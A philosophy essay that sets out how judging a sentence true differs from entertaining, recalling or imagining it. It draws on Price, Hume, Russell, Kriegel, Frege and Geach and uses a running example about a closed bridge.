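# What distinguishes judging a sentence true from merely entertaining or recalling it

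## Judging, entertaining, recalling and imagining: the distinctions

In the philosophy of mind, a judgement is a mental event in which a thinker takes something to be true. Much of what passes through a mind is not judgement. People wonder, suppose, daydream and hear old songs in their heads, and they can do all of this with the same sentences they use to state what they think. Marušić (2017), in *Judgment and belief, in early modern philosophy*, asks what separates merely thinking about something from judging it true, and reports that Descartes, Spinoza and Hume each gave a different answer. Philosophers still disagree.

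Ana is driving towards a river when she sees a detour sign, and the words "The bridge is closed" pass through her mind as she concludes that the bridge is closed. The same words might come to her in other situations. She might consider them at home while planning a route, with no information either way. She might recall them in the voice of the newsreader who said them on the radio yesterday, or imagine saying them to her brother. Only the first case makes it clear that Ana judges the bridge to be closed.

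In each case she has in mind a content, or proposition, namely that the bridge is closed. A content is true or false, and different people can share it. A German driver who thinks "Die Brücke ist gesperrt" thinks the same thing, so the content is not specific to English. (Strictly, the thoughts must also concern the same bridge on the same day, so we can assume the radio bulletin announced a closure for the whole week.) An attitude is the stance a thinker takes to a content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard pattern as a subject, an attitude and a proposition. For example, Ana believes that the bridge is closed, her brother doubts it, and the ferry operator hopes it is.

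Force is the feature of an act that makes it a judgement or an assertion of a content rather than a question, a supposition or a quotation of it. Ana can ask whether the bridge is closed, or say "Suppose the bridge is closed", without putting anything forward as true. If she tells her brother that the bridge is closed, she makes an assertion, which is the speech act of putting a content forward as true.

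In all four of Ana's cases the words are silent. Inner speech is the experience of words in one's mind without speaking aloud, and it may not involve saying anything. Gregory, in *Introduction to the Symposium on Inner Speech*, points out that inner speech appears to consist of auditory images, and that an auditory image usually represents a sound, as when one imagines cymbals crashing. If inner speech works like that, Ana only imagines what the sentence would sound like, and she has said nothing true or false. Most philosophers who work on the subject instead hold that inner speech is real speech without the sound. On either view, the words don't determine what Ana is doing. If she is really speaking, she could be reciting the sentence without meaning it, and if she is only imagining sounds, something other than the words must make her thought at the junction a judgement.

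### The event of judging and the state of believing

Ana's judgement at the junction is over in a moment, but her belief that the bridge is closed may last all week, even while she is asleep or thinking about something else. In *Lecture 1* of his Gifford Lectures, the British philosopher H. H. Price gives the example of his own belief that the earth is roughly spherical. He had held it for a very long time but seldom found himself actually assenting to it.

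He describes the lasting state as most philosophers of his day understood it, by listing what the believer would do or feel if the occasion arose. Ana would contradict someone who told her that the bridge was open. She would use the closure as a premise in working out when she will arrive, she would take the tunnel, and she would be surprised to see traffic crossing the bridge. A person may even count as believing something she has never thought about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States, which hardly anyone has considered and nearly everyone would accept at once.

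The event of judging and the state of believing usually go together, since judging is one common way of acquiring a belief, but they can also occur separately. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act and react as if they thought otherwise. He argues that their judgement in the moment diverges from their settled dispositions, and that they are somewhere between believing and not believing. In a more ordinary case, Ana reads a sign while driving, judges that the bridge is closed, and ten minutes later is on the approach road out of habit.

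Philosophers dispute whether the state of belief or the passing thought is more basic. On the older view that Price sets out, saying that a man believes throughout January that Oxford will win the boat race means that he would have a particular kind of experience whenever he considered the matter. On the newer view, the state is more basic, and the passing thought is one of its manifestations. A few philosophers reject the division itself. Matthew Boyle claims that belief is an act and not a state. Koziolek replies in *Belief as an Act of Reason* that Boyle conflates two senses of "act", the exercise of a rational capacity, which can be static, and an activity, which is an event.

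Nobody can therefore sort Ana's four thoughts by asking what she believes. She may have believed since Monday that the bridge is closed, and she may go on believing it, without judging it true at that moment, while the radio line runs through her head or while she rehearses a conversation with her brother.

When Ana plans her route on the map, she may decide to treat the bridge as closed even though she thinks it is probably open, because a wasted trip to the river would take her an hour. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means adopting a content as a premise for some purpose. Acceptance is more a matter of choice than belief is, and a person can have either without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Bratman's case of someone who believes that a ladder is stable but will not rely on that belief until he has checked the ladder, because a fall would be serious.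 A person can therefore reason from a premise without having judged it true.

### Price on entertaining a proposition

At the junction Ana does more than have the thought that the bridge is closed, but she does at least have it. Price calls this "entertaining" the proposition, and he devotes *Lecture 8* of his Gifford Lectures to it. He describes entertaining as the common element in believing, doubting, wondering, supposing, hoping and fearing. If Ana thinks that the bridge is closed and her brother rejects the idea, both must have the same proposition in mind, or they would not be disagreeing. If she first doubts it, then supposes it for the sake of argument and finally believes it, she entertains it throughout. Price claims only that nobody can believe, reject or question a proposition at a given moment without entertaining it at that moment. Entertaining it need not come first, since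 a person can believe something as soon as they think of it.

Price first suggests that to entertain a proposition is to know what it would be like for a sentence to be true, whether or not one believes it. His example is "There is a mouse in the bathroom". His listeners had no reason to accept or reject this, but they knew perfectly well what sort of situation it would describe. Entertaining a proposition does not require a way of checking it, since people can entertain the thought that it rained on Neptune three hours ago with no idea how to find out. It does not strictly require words either, because a picture or a gesture can take the place of a sentence.

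Price accepts that this knowledge is necessary for entertaining a proposition but denies that it is enough, because entertaining happens at a particular time and knowing does not. Ana knew all last year what it would be like for the bridge to be closed, but she was not entertaining the proposition all year. Understanding, at least in its usual sense, is not enough for the same reason, since it would be odd to say that Ana stops understanding the sentence when her attention moves on.

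"Considering" names something that happens at a time, but it includes too much. To consider whether there is a mouse in the bathroom is to ask how it got in, whether through the door, through a hole in the wainscoting or brought in by the cat, and how to get it out. Price recalls an Oxford teacher who felt bound to consider every sentence of a philosophical book and hardly ever got past the second page. "Realizing" also includes too much, because to realize fully what the sentence describes, one would also have to run through everything it leaves open, such as where in the bathroom the mouse is and whether it is awake. Ordinary understanding is far too quick for this. Price reckons that a fast talker gets through twenty sentences a minute and that listeners can sometimes keep up.

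Price also rejects "inspecting". Bernard Bolzano and Alexius Meinong had taken propositions to be timeless objects that the mind surveys, and G. F. Stout and C. D. Broad had said something similar about unrealised possibilities. On the latter view, someone who falsely thinks that New College kitchen has fifteen resident cats is looking at the possibility of fifteen cats. Price replies that when he attends to what goes on in him, it is not like looking at anything. The visual language ("I see what you mean") is a metaphor that people mistake for an explanation. Appealing to mental pictures does not solve the problem. Ana may picture a barrier across a road, but she must still take the picture as showing what a closed bridge would be like, which she cannot do just by looking at it more closely.

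On Price's own account, to entertain a proposition is to be aware, perhaps very briefly, of what it would be like for the sentence to be true. This awareness includes a readiness to follow out the consequences and a readiness to recognise the situation if one met it. Ana at her map is ready to go on to the thought that the tunnel will be jammed and dinner late, whether or not she does, and to recognise the barriers and the empty roadway if she saw them. Price insists that both kinds of readiness are more than abilities, which she has even when asleep. He compares them to being poised to run, which is more than being able to run and less than running. He also says that they are felt, and that they are present even when the thinker disbelieves the proposition and does not expect to meet the situation. He thinks entertaining also involves something that one can only point to and not analyse.

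Price's rejections are more convincing than his positive account. His case against "knowing" and "considering" rests on facts about timing that anyone can check. His case for felt readiness rests on his own introspection and on asking listeners to find the same in themselves. A critic could grant that Ana is ready to draw consequences but deny that she feels this readiness. Price also limits himself to empirical propositions, and readiness to recognise a situation does little to explain the thought that there is no largest prime number. Both kinds of readiness are present in judging and in merely entertaining, so neither is meant to separate the two. In the traditional theory that Price is reconstructing, the difference comes from a further attitude, assent.

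Price is inclined to think that people sometimes entertain a proposition without taking any other attitude to it, though he calls this "not very common". He says he sometimes hears or reads a sentence and understands it in a perfectly neutral way, without belief, doubt, hope or fear. His theory does not need such cases, since it requires only that entertaining be a common element in the other attitudes.

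Kriegel (2013), in *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude*, gives neutrality a much larger role, treating it as the distinguishing feature of entertaining. He ranks entertaining as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire. On his view, to believe something is to take a position on whether it is true, to desire it is to take a position on whether it is good, and to entertain it is to do neither. He proposes calling entertaining "considering" when it is engaged and "contemplating" when it is disengaged. Ana at her map is considering whether the bridge is closed. She is engaged because she wants to know, but still neutral because wanting to know is not having a view. Someone who dwells on a scene of world peace because it is soothing is contemplating it, and is also neutral. Kriegel's "considering" is less demanding than Price's because it does not require working out any consequences.

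### Recalling a line and remembering a fact

A person can recall a sentence perfectly and have no view about whether it is true. Children sing that London Bridge is falling down without forming any opinion about London's bridges. Recall of this kind is accurate if the wording is right, whether or not the sentence is true. When the newsreader's sentence about the bridge simply comes back to Ana, she has recalled it correctly if those were the words, and incorrectly if the newsreader actually spoke of the tunnel.

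Remembering that the bridge is closed does involve belief. Frise's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes a theory on which remembering that something is so requires knowing that it is so. If knowledge requires belief, as most philosophers think, then on this theory Ana cannot remember that the bridge is closed without believing it.

Suppose that Ana learned of the closure yesterday, and that today a reliable neighbour tells her, mistakenly, that the station had replayed an old bulletin. She now has reason to doubt that the bridge is closed, perhaps enough that she no longer knows it. The theory then has the awkward implication that she has stopped remembering it because of what the neighbour told her, without forgetting anything. Bernecker (2010) goes further, arguing that memory implies neither belief nor justification. Defenders of the theory reply that the supposed counterexamples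 are not clear enough to overturn it. This dispute concerns unusual cases. Someone who remembers that the bridge is closed normally believes it, whereas people can often recall a line about a bridge without believing it.

When the radio line comes back to Ana, she may also remember hearing the bulletin while she was washing up, which is memory of an event rather than of a fact about the bridge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* illustrates the difference by noting that people remember that Plato taught Aristotle, but nobody alive remembers Plato teaching Aristotle. She may also remember that the newsreader said the bridge was closed, which does involve a belief, but one about the broadcast. She could easily go on to take the station's word for it and judge that the bridge is closed, but this is a further step, which a listener who distrusted the station would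 not take.

### Imagining an exchange

When Ana imagines telling her brother "The bridge is closed," she imagines making an assertion. In the imagined scene she may well judge that the bridge is closed, but she need not actually judge that it is. She might be rehearsing a true excuse, or a false one because she does not want to go to dinner. If the excuse is false, she has imagined telling a lie without lying to anyone.

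The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes a comparison Daniel Gregory once drew between imagined speech and acting. An actor who delivers a line really does speak, but he is representing someone else's speech and does not put the line forward as true. On this comparison, imagined speech differs from ordinary inner speech in the way the actor's lines differ from his conversation in the dressing room. In the same way, a judgement inside an imagined scene is a pretended judgement.

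The line between the two is not sharp, however. The same entry reports Johannes Roessler's point that people imagine for different purposes. Ana might imagine answering her brother's question about the bridge in order to find the correct answer. If the imagined answer is false, her imagining fails, as an assertion would, and Roessler calls such an act "in some ways tantamount to an assertion". Some people also report that part of their ordinary inner speech is in other people's voices, which makes it hard to say where talking to oneself stops and imagining a conversation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this question as largely unexplored.

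An account of judgement therefore has to explain how the act can differ when the words and content are the same. It has to identify something present when Ana reads the road sign but missing, or present only in pretence, when she puzzles over her map, replays the newsreader's line or rehearses what to tell her brother.

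## The view that judging is a feeling of conviction

One answer is that judging feels different from merely having the thought. When Ana reads the detour sign, the thought that the bridge is closed comes with a feeling of conviction that it lacks when she puzzles over her map. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known version of this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and revised it in an appendix the following year.

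### Hume on force and vivacity

In *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, Hume imagines someone telling him that Caesar died in his bed. Hume does not believe it, but he understands it perfectly and forms all the same ideas as the speaker, so the speaker's belief cannot consist in a further idea that Hume lacks. Adding the idea of existence would not explain the difference, because Hume thinks the idea of God and the idea of God as existing are exactly the same. He concludes that belief must lie in how a person conceives something.

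His account of this manner depends on his theory that everything in the mind is either an impression, such as the sight of a barrier across a road, or an idea, which is a copy of an impression, such as the thought of the barrier an hour later. The two differ only in "force and vivacity", roughly how strongly they strike us. Hume argues that an idea can become livelier and still be an idea of the same thing, just as a shade of colour can become brighter and still be the same shade. Any other change would produce a different shade or an idea of something else. Believing something does not change what one is thinking of, so it can only make the idea livelier. Hume therefore defines a belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression".

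The second half of the definition is about where the liveliness comes from. Ana has usually found roads closed beyond detour signs, so seeing this sign brings the idea of a closed bridge to mind, and some of the liveliness of the sight passes to the idea. When she is at home with her map, she has no sign to look at, so the idea stays faint.

The theory is also meant to explain why beliefs affect what people do. Hume, in *Of the influence of belief*, points out that people would never have peace if every passing idea of pleasure or pain moved them to act. If only present sensations moved them, they could never avoid a danger they saw coming. Belief avoids both problems by making some ideas enough like sensations to influence the will. This is why Ana turns towards the tunnel when she believes that the bridge is closed, but stays in her chair when she is only wondering whether it is.

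### Why belief cannot be an extra idea

In the appendix, Hume says that belief must be either a new idea that we join to the original one, such as an idea of reality, or "a peculiar feeling or sentiment". He repeats that we have no separate idea of existence to join to the original, and adds that people can combine their ideas however they please. Ana can imagine wings on a horse or a barrier on a bridge. If believing meant adding one more idea, she could add it to anything, and so believe anything she liked. But she cannot decide to believe that the bridge is closed, even though she can decide to treat it as closed when planning her route.

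This is a good argument against the extra idea, but it supports the feeling only by elimination, and Hume's two options are not the only ones. An act of assent might be just as involuntary as a feeling if evidence compels it. Ana also cannot simply choose to have a lasting readiness to reason and act as though the bridge were closed. The argument from control therefore gives no reason to prefer a feeling to these alternatives.

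### Vivid fiction and Hume's second thoughts

In 1739 Hume illustrated his theory with two people who read the same book, one as a romance and the other as a true history. Both get the same ideas in the same order, but he claims that the second reader imagines the events in a livelier way and even forms a notion of the characters' faces. This is doubtful, because a gripping novel can be far more vivid than a work of history, and its readers still don't believe it.

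Hume came to see this problem and revised his account. He first wrote that a poet in the heat of composition has "a counterfeit belief", which the least reflection dispels. This places poetry just short of belief on a single scale of liveliness. In the replacement passage, he allows that a poetic description may present an object in livelier colours than a historical narrative does, but insists that it never feels the same as belief. He argues that a passion that is disagreeable in real life can be highly enjoyable in a tragedy, so it must feel different there, and he infers that the ideas behind it feel different too.

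Jacovides (2024), in *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief*, argues that Hume's main arguments in the *Treatise* assume that ideas of the same object can differ only in vivacity. In the appendix, Hume withdraws this assumption and says that they can differ in feeling, a broader category than vivacity. On Jacovides's reading, Hume ends up with two kinds of vivacity, one belonging to mental imagery and the other to belief. A novel may produce more vivid imagery than a list of purchases from a land registry, even though the reader believes the list and not the novel. Jacovides considers this an improvement, because believing that Dover is the capital of Delaware is not plausibly more vivid than imagining Dracula biting Lucy.

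With this improvement, Hume can say much less about what the feeling is. He tries "force, or vivacity, or solidity, or firmness, or steadiness", and says there is no point in disputing terms as long as we agree about the thing. Finally, he says that its proper name is "belief" and appeals to everyone's own experience of it.

He also suggests that fiction feels different partly because readers reflect on it. They notice that a story's vigour comes from the writer's eloquence and that the story is connected with nothing real, so they only "lend" themselves to it. But noticing that a story is connected with nothing real is already making a judgement about it. To that extent, the difference in feeling results from the reader's disbelief.

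### James and Russell on the belief-feeling

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher and psychologist William James called belief "the sense of reality" and thought it more like an emotion than anything else. He noted that alcohol heightens it, and that nitrous oxide can fill people with conviction while leaving them unable to say what they are convinced of. If James is right, the feeling can occur without any content. This would make no sense on Hume's original theory, in which liveliness is a property of an idea and so can't occur without one.

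Bertrand Russell developed the view in Lecture XII of *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He thought that believing that Columbus crossed the Atlantic differs from believing that two and two are four only in what is believed. Conversely, one can have different attitudes to the same content, as when one expects an egg for breakfast, remembers having had one, or merely thinks of one while falling asleep. Russell distinguished at least three belief-feelings: memory, expectation and bare assent. Each stays the same whatever content it accompanies. He admitted he could not analyse the sensations that make them up.

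Russell's main argument for an inner difference is that believing and merely considering have different effects. Someone who says "Suppose there were an escaped tiger coming along the street" calls up the same images as someone who says that there is one, but only the second speaker is likely to make us run. Russell reasons that if believing and considering were exactly alike in themselves, their effects would be exactly alike too. This does not follow, because the effects of a thought may also depend on the rest of the thinker's mind, just as two identical matches have very different effects if one is struck in a room full of gas.

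Russell is more convincing when he says that it is not enough for the feeling and the content to occur together. Ana may remember with full conviction that it is Tuesday while merely considering whether the bridge is closed. She does not thereby judge that the bridge is closed, because her conviction is about the day. Russell therefore requires a specific relation between the feeling and the content. This gives a natural account of the radio line that comes back to Ana, since her feeling of memory is about the newsreader saying those words and not about the bridge being closed.

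But Russell does not explain how the feeling of conviction must be related to a thought for a person to believe it, and James's nitrous oxide example makes this omission serious. Russell speculates that much apparent revelation occurs when an unattached feeling of conviction becomes attached to whatever thought the person happens to be having. Before that, the person has both the feeling and the thought but does not believe the thought. The person then comes to believe it because the relation between the two changes, while the feeling stays the same.

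### Kriegel on presenting something as true

Kriegel avoids this difficulty by making the feeling part of the attitude, so that it cannot be separated from the attitude's content. He argues more generally that attitudes must have a felt character. Most philosophers of mind define attitudes by their causes and effects. They define belief, for example, as the state that perception tends to produce and that combines with desire to produce action. Kriegel objects that if we understand each attitude only through its connections to the others, we never understand any of them. He adds that belief might be connected to perceiving just as desire is connected to trying, in which case we could swap belief and desire without changing the pattern of connections. He concludes that we must know at least some attitudes directly, by what it is like to have them. A defender of the causal approach could reply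 that perception runs from the world to the mind while action runs from the mind to the world, so the two halves of the pattern are not interchangeable.

Kriegel argues in *The Character of Cognitive Phenomenology* that the felt character of judging is that it presents its content as true. He contrasts this with presenting a content that includes a claim to truth. Ana, looking at her map, can consider the thought "It is true that the bridge is closed" without judging it true. Kriegel's own example is the opening of Balzac's *Father Goriot*, which assures the reader that everything in the book is true. The assurance is part of the novel, so it cannot turn the novel into a report. Similarly, adding to the content a person entertains cannot turn entertaining into judging. This is close to Hume's point that existence adds nothing to an idea, but it does not rely on vivacity.

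Entertaining has its own felt character, and the most important part of it is neutrality. Considering, which aims to settle what to believe, and contemplating, which does not, are both neutral, but Kriegel finds that they feel subtly different. There might be two kinds of entertaining, or there might be one kind, which in considering is accompanied by a desire to know the truth. Kriegel provisionally prefers the second explanation because it requires fewer basic attitudes.

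Kriegel also separates vividness from judging. Someone might entertain a clause of the US Constitution, then drink some espresso and entertain the same clause much more alertly. The thought has become more vivid, but the person is no closer to affirming it. This distinction offers a simple account of gripping novels, whose events come vividly to the reader's mind without seeming true.

He is inclined to say that judging consists of entertaining a content and affirming it, and that we feel the affirming. He reasons that a person must have a proposition in mind to know what she is judging, doubting or supposing, so entertaining is plausibly part of all these attitudes. He calls the considerations for this analysis "somewhat inconclusive", and allows that judging might instead be a basic attitude with no parts. Either way, he holds that judging feels different from merely entertaining.

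### Judgements that leave one cold

Suppose Ana buys eight cinema tickets at seven pounds each, thinks "seven eights are fifty-six", and hands over the money. She judges that seven eights are fifty-six, but she may notice no feeling of conviction. The example concerns her judgement at that moment rather than her lasting belief, because nobody claims that a lasting belief has to feel like anything.

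Hume can exempt this case because he means his theory to cover only matters of fact. He thinks that when a proposition can be proved, nobody can conceive the opposite. But people get their sums wrong, and a child who thinks that seven eights are fifty-four seems to believe something that Hume says she cannot conceive. Even if the exemption worked, it would not help him with Dover and Delaware. Hume himself noticed that when we see a person's legs and infer that the rest of the body is there, no distinct feeling accompanies the inference. He used this to argue against treating belief as a separate impression attached to an idea. Jacovides sympathizes with the observation but points out that Hume is still committed to a distinctive feeling in every belief.

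Kriegel can accept that the sum stirs no emotion in Ana, because a thought can present its content as true without any warmth or excitement. If the salesman told Ana that the total was fifty-four pounds, she would no doubt feel some resistance. But that would be a new feeling on a later occasion, and it would show only that she was already disposed to disagree.

Feelings of conviction can also grow or fade while the evidence stays the same. Hume observes that a coward readily believes every report of danger, and that swindlers are believed more readily when they make grand claims than modest ones, because astonishment makes the ideas more vivid. These cases do not refute him, since the feeling and the belief grow together, and a theory of what belief is need not say that people believe only what the evidence supports.

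The view has difficulty with cases in which the feeling changes but the judgement does not. Ana locks her front door, checks it, and then lies in bed with a nagging sense that it is open. She doesn't get up, and if asked, she would say without hesitation that it was locked. Hume comes close to describing such a case when he says that general rules stop us from increasing our belief every time an idea becomes livelier. He adds that we give full conviction to an opinion that admits of no doubt, even when it has less force than some of our other opinions. But if people can correct for the force of an idea, belief cannot simply be that force. Hume could answer that the correction also alters the feeling, since he compares it to how an object twenty feet away seems as large as one of the same size at ten. That answer does not fit Ana, whose nagging feeling persists even though she judges that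 the door is locked.

Kriegel explains Ana's case by separating judgement from confidence, which others treat as part of assent itself. On his view, Ana judges that the door is locked, which is all or nothing, and also has a further state about how likely that judgement is to be true, which comes in degrees. Her unease affects only the second state. This fits the case well, but it implies that being sure of something is a thought about one's own thoughts. A small child can be surer that there is a dog in the kitchen than that there is one in the garden, yet she probably has no view about her judgements.

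### What the reply costs

Anyone could test Hume's original theory. It implied that people believe whatever they conceive vividly enough, but readers of novels vividly conceive events without believing that they happened. Kriegel avoids such counterexamples by making no claim about how strong the feeling is, but this makes it hard to say what would count as a counterexample to his own theory. If Ana reports that she worked out the price of the tickets without experiencing the sum as true, Kriegel could answer that the experience was too slight for her to notice, or that she did not consciously judge. He holds that a conscious act is a judgement if and only if it includes this experience, and he offers no way of detecting the experience from outside.

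Jacovides raises a similar worry about Hume's later account, which may become trivial once the feeling of belief is no longer ordinary vividness. Hume can at least reply that he still makes a substantial claim in his wider theory, that the feeling passes from a present impression to the ideas that experience has associated with it. Kriegel connects judging to evidence mainly through further feelings, such as those of being rationally compelled and of having enough support.

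His positive evidence is that people can tell by introspection whether they are judging something or merely entertaining it, which he thinks would be impossible if the two felt the same. A critic can reply that Ana knows she has made up her mind because she has just stopped wondering and turned the car, not because of how the thought felt. Daniel Gregory has also considered whether a feeling of sincerity could identify real inner assertions. One objection is that people can imagine feelings too.

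Kriegel concedes that he can never be certain that other people have the same feature in mind when they look for it. To address this, he lists twenty-three claims about what making a judgement is like. According to these claims, judging involves, among other things, a sense of coming down on one side of a question, a sense that one could not have judged otherwise at will, and a finality that is only provisional because one could reopen the inquiry. The list can pick out the right experience even if some of the claims are false. He compares this approach to physics, where one can characterise elementary particles only by their lawful relations to one another.

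The list describes judgements that a person reaches after weighing the evidence, which Kriegel distinguishes from thoughts that just occur to someone, so it may not fit Ana's instant reaction to a road sign very well. The comparison with physics is also generous, because physicists can check each other's claims about particles with instruments, while the claims on Kriegel's list can be checked only by more introspection, which is not always conclusive. For example, the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that rejecting a proposition feels different from accepting its negation, so denying that the bridge is open would be a different experience from affirming that it is not open. Kriegel says he cannot tell whether Brentano was right, and he lists both possibilities as alternatives.

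## The view that judging adds assent to a neutral thought

A philosopher could accept Kriegel's idea that judging is entertaining a content and affirming it, but reject his claim that people feel the affirming. On this view, Ana first has the thought that the bridge is closed, which commits her to nothing, and then assents to it. When she puzzles over her map, she has the same thought without the assent.

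### Descartes and Frege on grasping and judging

The French philosopher René Descartes held that one faculty, the understanding, presents a complete content, and another, the will, assents to it or dissents from it in a separate act. As Marušić explains, Descartes was rejecting a tradition going back to Aristotle, on which judging that snow is white is simply affirming whiteness of snow.

In his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes used this division to explain why people make mistakes. Error arises when the will affirms something that the understanding has not clearly perceived, not when someone merely has an idea. People can avoid it by withholding assent. If Ana sees a distant smudge that might be a barrier, she can wait to judge until she gets closer. But Descartes did not think that people are always free to refuse assent. He said that when he perceived something very clearly, he could not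 help judging it to be true.

The German logician Gottlob Frege drew a similar division without the two faculties. He used "thought" for a content that several people can share, not for anyone's act of thinking it. In a fragment from 1897, collected in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he distinguished three stages. Thinking is grasping a thought, judging is inwardly recognising that it is true, and asserting is communicating that recognition. Ana grasps the thought that the bridge is closed when she wonders about it at home, judges it true at the junction, and asserts it when she phones her brother. In notes from 1919, Frege introduced a thought as something about which we can ask "Is it true?" The question Ana asks over her map therefore has the same content as the answer she gets from the sign.

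The word "recognition" causes a difficulty, because people can normally recognise only what is there. Frege likewise says in *Sense and Reference* (published in English in 1948) that a judgement is the recognition of a thought's truth and not merely the comprehension of the thought. Suppose that a prankster put up the detour sign and the bridge is open. Ana then has no truth to recognise, yet she has surely judged that the bridge is closed. Mark Textor reads Frege as accepting the awkward consequence that she has at most tried to judge. Van der Schaar disagrees in *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* (2018), noting that Frege speaks of a "pseudo-inference" when someone reasons from false premises but does not seem to speak of a pseudo-judgement when someone takes a falsehood to be true. Whatever Frege meant, it is safer to say that judging is taking a thought to be true, so that Ana's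 false judgement is still a judgement and not a supposition.

Frege's logical notation has a sign for judgement, ⊢. The horizontal line introduces a content, and the short vertical line at its left end, the judgement stroke, marks that the writer judges the content to be true. An ordinary declarative sentence usually both introduces a content and presents it as true, whereas Frege's notation separates the two. In a draft letter of 1914, he wrote that an inference would lack something essential without the stroke on its premises. Van der Schaar explains that, for Frege, reasoning goes from judgements to a further judgement. Someone who merely entertains the premises of a proof has not established its conclusion. Frege also required that the premises be known, which rules out working out what would follow from an assumption. Van der Schaar agrees with Frege's critics that he should have allowed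 for this.

### Geach's argument from the word "if"

The British philosopher Peter Geach gave the standard argument for separating content from force. He credited the idea to Frege, and philosophers now call it the Frege-Geach point. Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, traces it to an essay Geach published in 1960, but the fuller version is in Geach (1965), *Assertion*. The argument concerns inferences such as this one:

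- If the bridge is closed, Ana is late.
- The bridge is closed.
- So Ana is late.

The words "the bridge is closed" occur in both premises, but only someone who asserts the premise without "if" claims that the bridge is closed. Ana's brother could assert the premise with "if" while expecting her on time, because he thinks the bridge is open. Yet the words must mean the same in both premises, or the conclusion would not follow. The inference "If Ana is at the bank, her feet are wet; Ana is at the bank; so her feet are wet" fails if "bank" means the riverside in one premise and the place where she keeps her money in the other.

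Asserting cannot be part of what "the bridge is closed" means. If it were, and the words kept this meaning after "if", then Ana's brother would have claimed that the bridge is closed, which he has not. If the words lost this meaning after "if", they would mean different things in the two premises, and the inference about Ana, which is good, would fail in the same way as the one about the bank.

Gilbert Ryle had denied that the same statement occurs in both premises. Nobody states anything in an "if" clause, so he thought the clause was no more a statement than a licence to export bicycles is a bicycle. He concluded that "If the bridge is closed, Ana is late" is a licence to infer that Ana is late from the fact that the bridge is closed, rather than a premise. If it were a premise, he argued, we would need a further premise saying that the conclusion follows from the first two, then another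 saying it follows from those three, and so on for ever.

Geach replies that the word "statement" is misleading, because it suggests that somebody is stating something. A speaker can put a content forward for consideration without asserting it. The regress does not begin, because the two premises already guarantee the conclusion. "The bridge is closed" alone does not guarantee it, since Ana might have set off early, and no licence can change that. He adds that the truth or falsity of "Either the bridge is closed or the radio station made a mistake" depends on whether its parts are true, although the speaker asserts neither part. The parts must therefore be true or false without anyone asserting them. (The bridge is this report's example; Geach uses letters.)

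Geach used the point against several theories of his day, including the theory that calling an act bad is condemning it, not describing it. He imagines a father who reasons that if doing a thing is bad, getting your little brother to do it is bad; that tormenting the cat is bad; and that getting your little brother to torment the cat is therefore bad. For the argument to work, "bad" has to mean the same thing throughout, but the father condemns nothing in the "if" clause. So the word's meaning cannot be to condemn, even though people often use it that way.

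Geach also argues against Descartes's view that dissent is a separate act. Someone who says "If the bridge isn't closed, Ana is on time" does not reject the thought that the bridge is closed. The word "not" is therefore part of the content, and we can describe rejecting a thought as judging its negation to be true. Geach says that separate acts of assent and rejection would complicate logic for no benefit. He suggests that psychology is similar, since an incredulous man believes the contrary of what people tell him and does not engage in a special activity of unbelieving. Using a single act does simplify logic, but it does not settle the psychological question, because Brentano could still be right that assent and rejection feel different.

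The argument from "if" shows that a content is separable from the force with which someone puts it forward, but it does not show what force is. Force could be a feeling of conviction, an act of assent or the thought's later effects, since none of these is part of the content. The argument also does not show that people grasp a content neutrally before they judge it. Geach mentions the possibility that a thought has the force of an assertion unless it occurs inside a larger thought. He does not insist on this theory, but he says it is compatible with everything in his argument. It would explain Spinoza's example of a boy who thinks of nothing but a winged horse and cannot help assenting to it. If the theory were true, Ana would judge by default, without a second step.

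### Why adding words cannot supply the force

If judging adds something to a thought, putting "It is true that" in front of the thought does not express what it adds. As Kriegel points out, a person can merely consider a thought that begins this way, and someone who says "If it is true that the bridge is closed, Ana is late" makes no claim about the bridge. Frege remarks in a fragment of 1906 that "It is true that 2 is prime" adds nothing to "2 is prime". Either sentence can express a judgement, but not because of the word "true". According to Frege, an actor who says "The thought that 5 is a prime number is true" on stage only expresses a thought.

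Frege may have made this mistake himself. In his first book on logic, *Begriffsschrift* (1879), he described the judgement stroke as a predicate common to all judgements, meaning roughly "is a fact". Geach thinks that Frege confused force with content here and later corrected himself. Van der Schaar thinks that he never meant the description literally, since he immediately added that this was not a matter of subject and predicate in the ordinary sense. She also notes that his rules forbid putting a negation sign in front of the judgement stroke, whereas "is a fact" can be negated. On either reading, "is a fact" could not have marked a sentence as judged true, because it can occur in an "if" clause like any other predicate.

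Ana might instead think "I judge that the bridge is closed." This thought is about Ana, and she can entertain it without accepting it. For example, she might wonder whether she does judge that the bridge is closed, or reason that if she does, she ought to warn her brother. Van der Schaar makes a similar point about reports of other people's judgements. A sentence attributing a judgement to Othello describes him, and a logician who asserts that sentence still needs a separate sign to show that she is asserting it.

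Some phrases carry an assertion into an "if" clause. Someone who says "If Ana is aware of the fact that the bridge is closed, she will take the tunnel" commits himself to the bridge being closed. Geach treats such sentences as two assertions combined and sets them aside as special cases. Even these phrases have this effect only when the speaker is in earnest. An actor could say the whole sentence on stage without asserting anything.

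Apart from such cases, Geach finds only a rough clue to assertion in ordinary language. If a sentence stands by itself in a work of nonfiction, the reader can presume that the author is asserting it. Readers cannot presume this about verse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can utter "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" just because it sounds beautiful.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no sign could guarantee that a speaker is asserting a sentence. Banno and Harry Hindu discuss his example on an internet philosophy forum. An actor's part requires him to shout that there is a fire and tell everyone to look at the smoke. During the performance a real fire breaks out, and he tries to warn the audience, but everything he could shout is already in his part. A special sign of assertion would not help, because the playwright would have included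 it in the part too.

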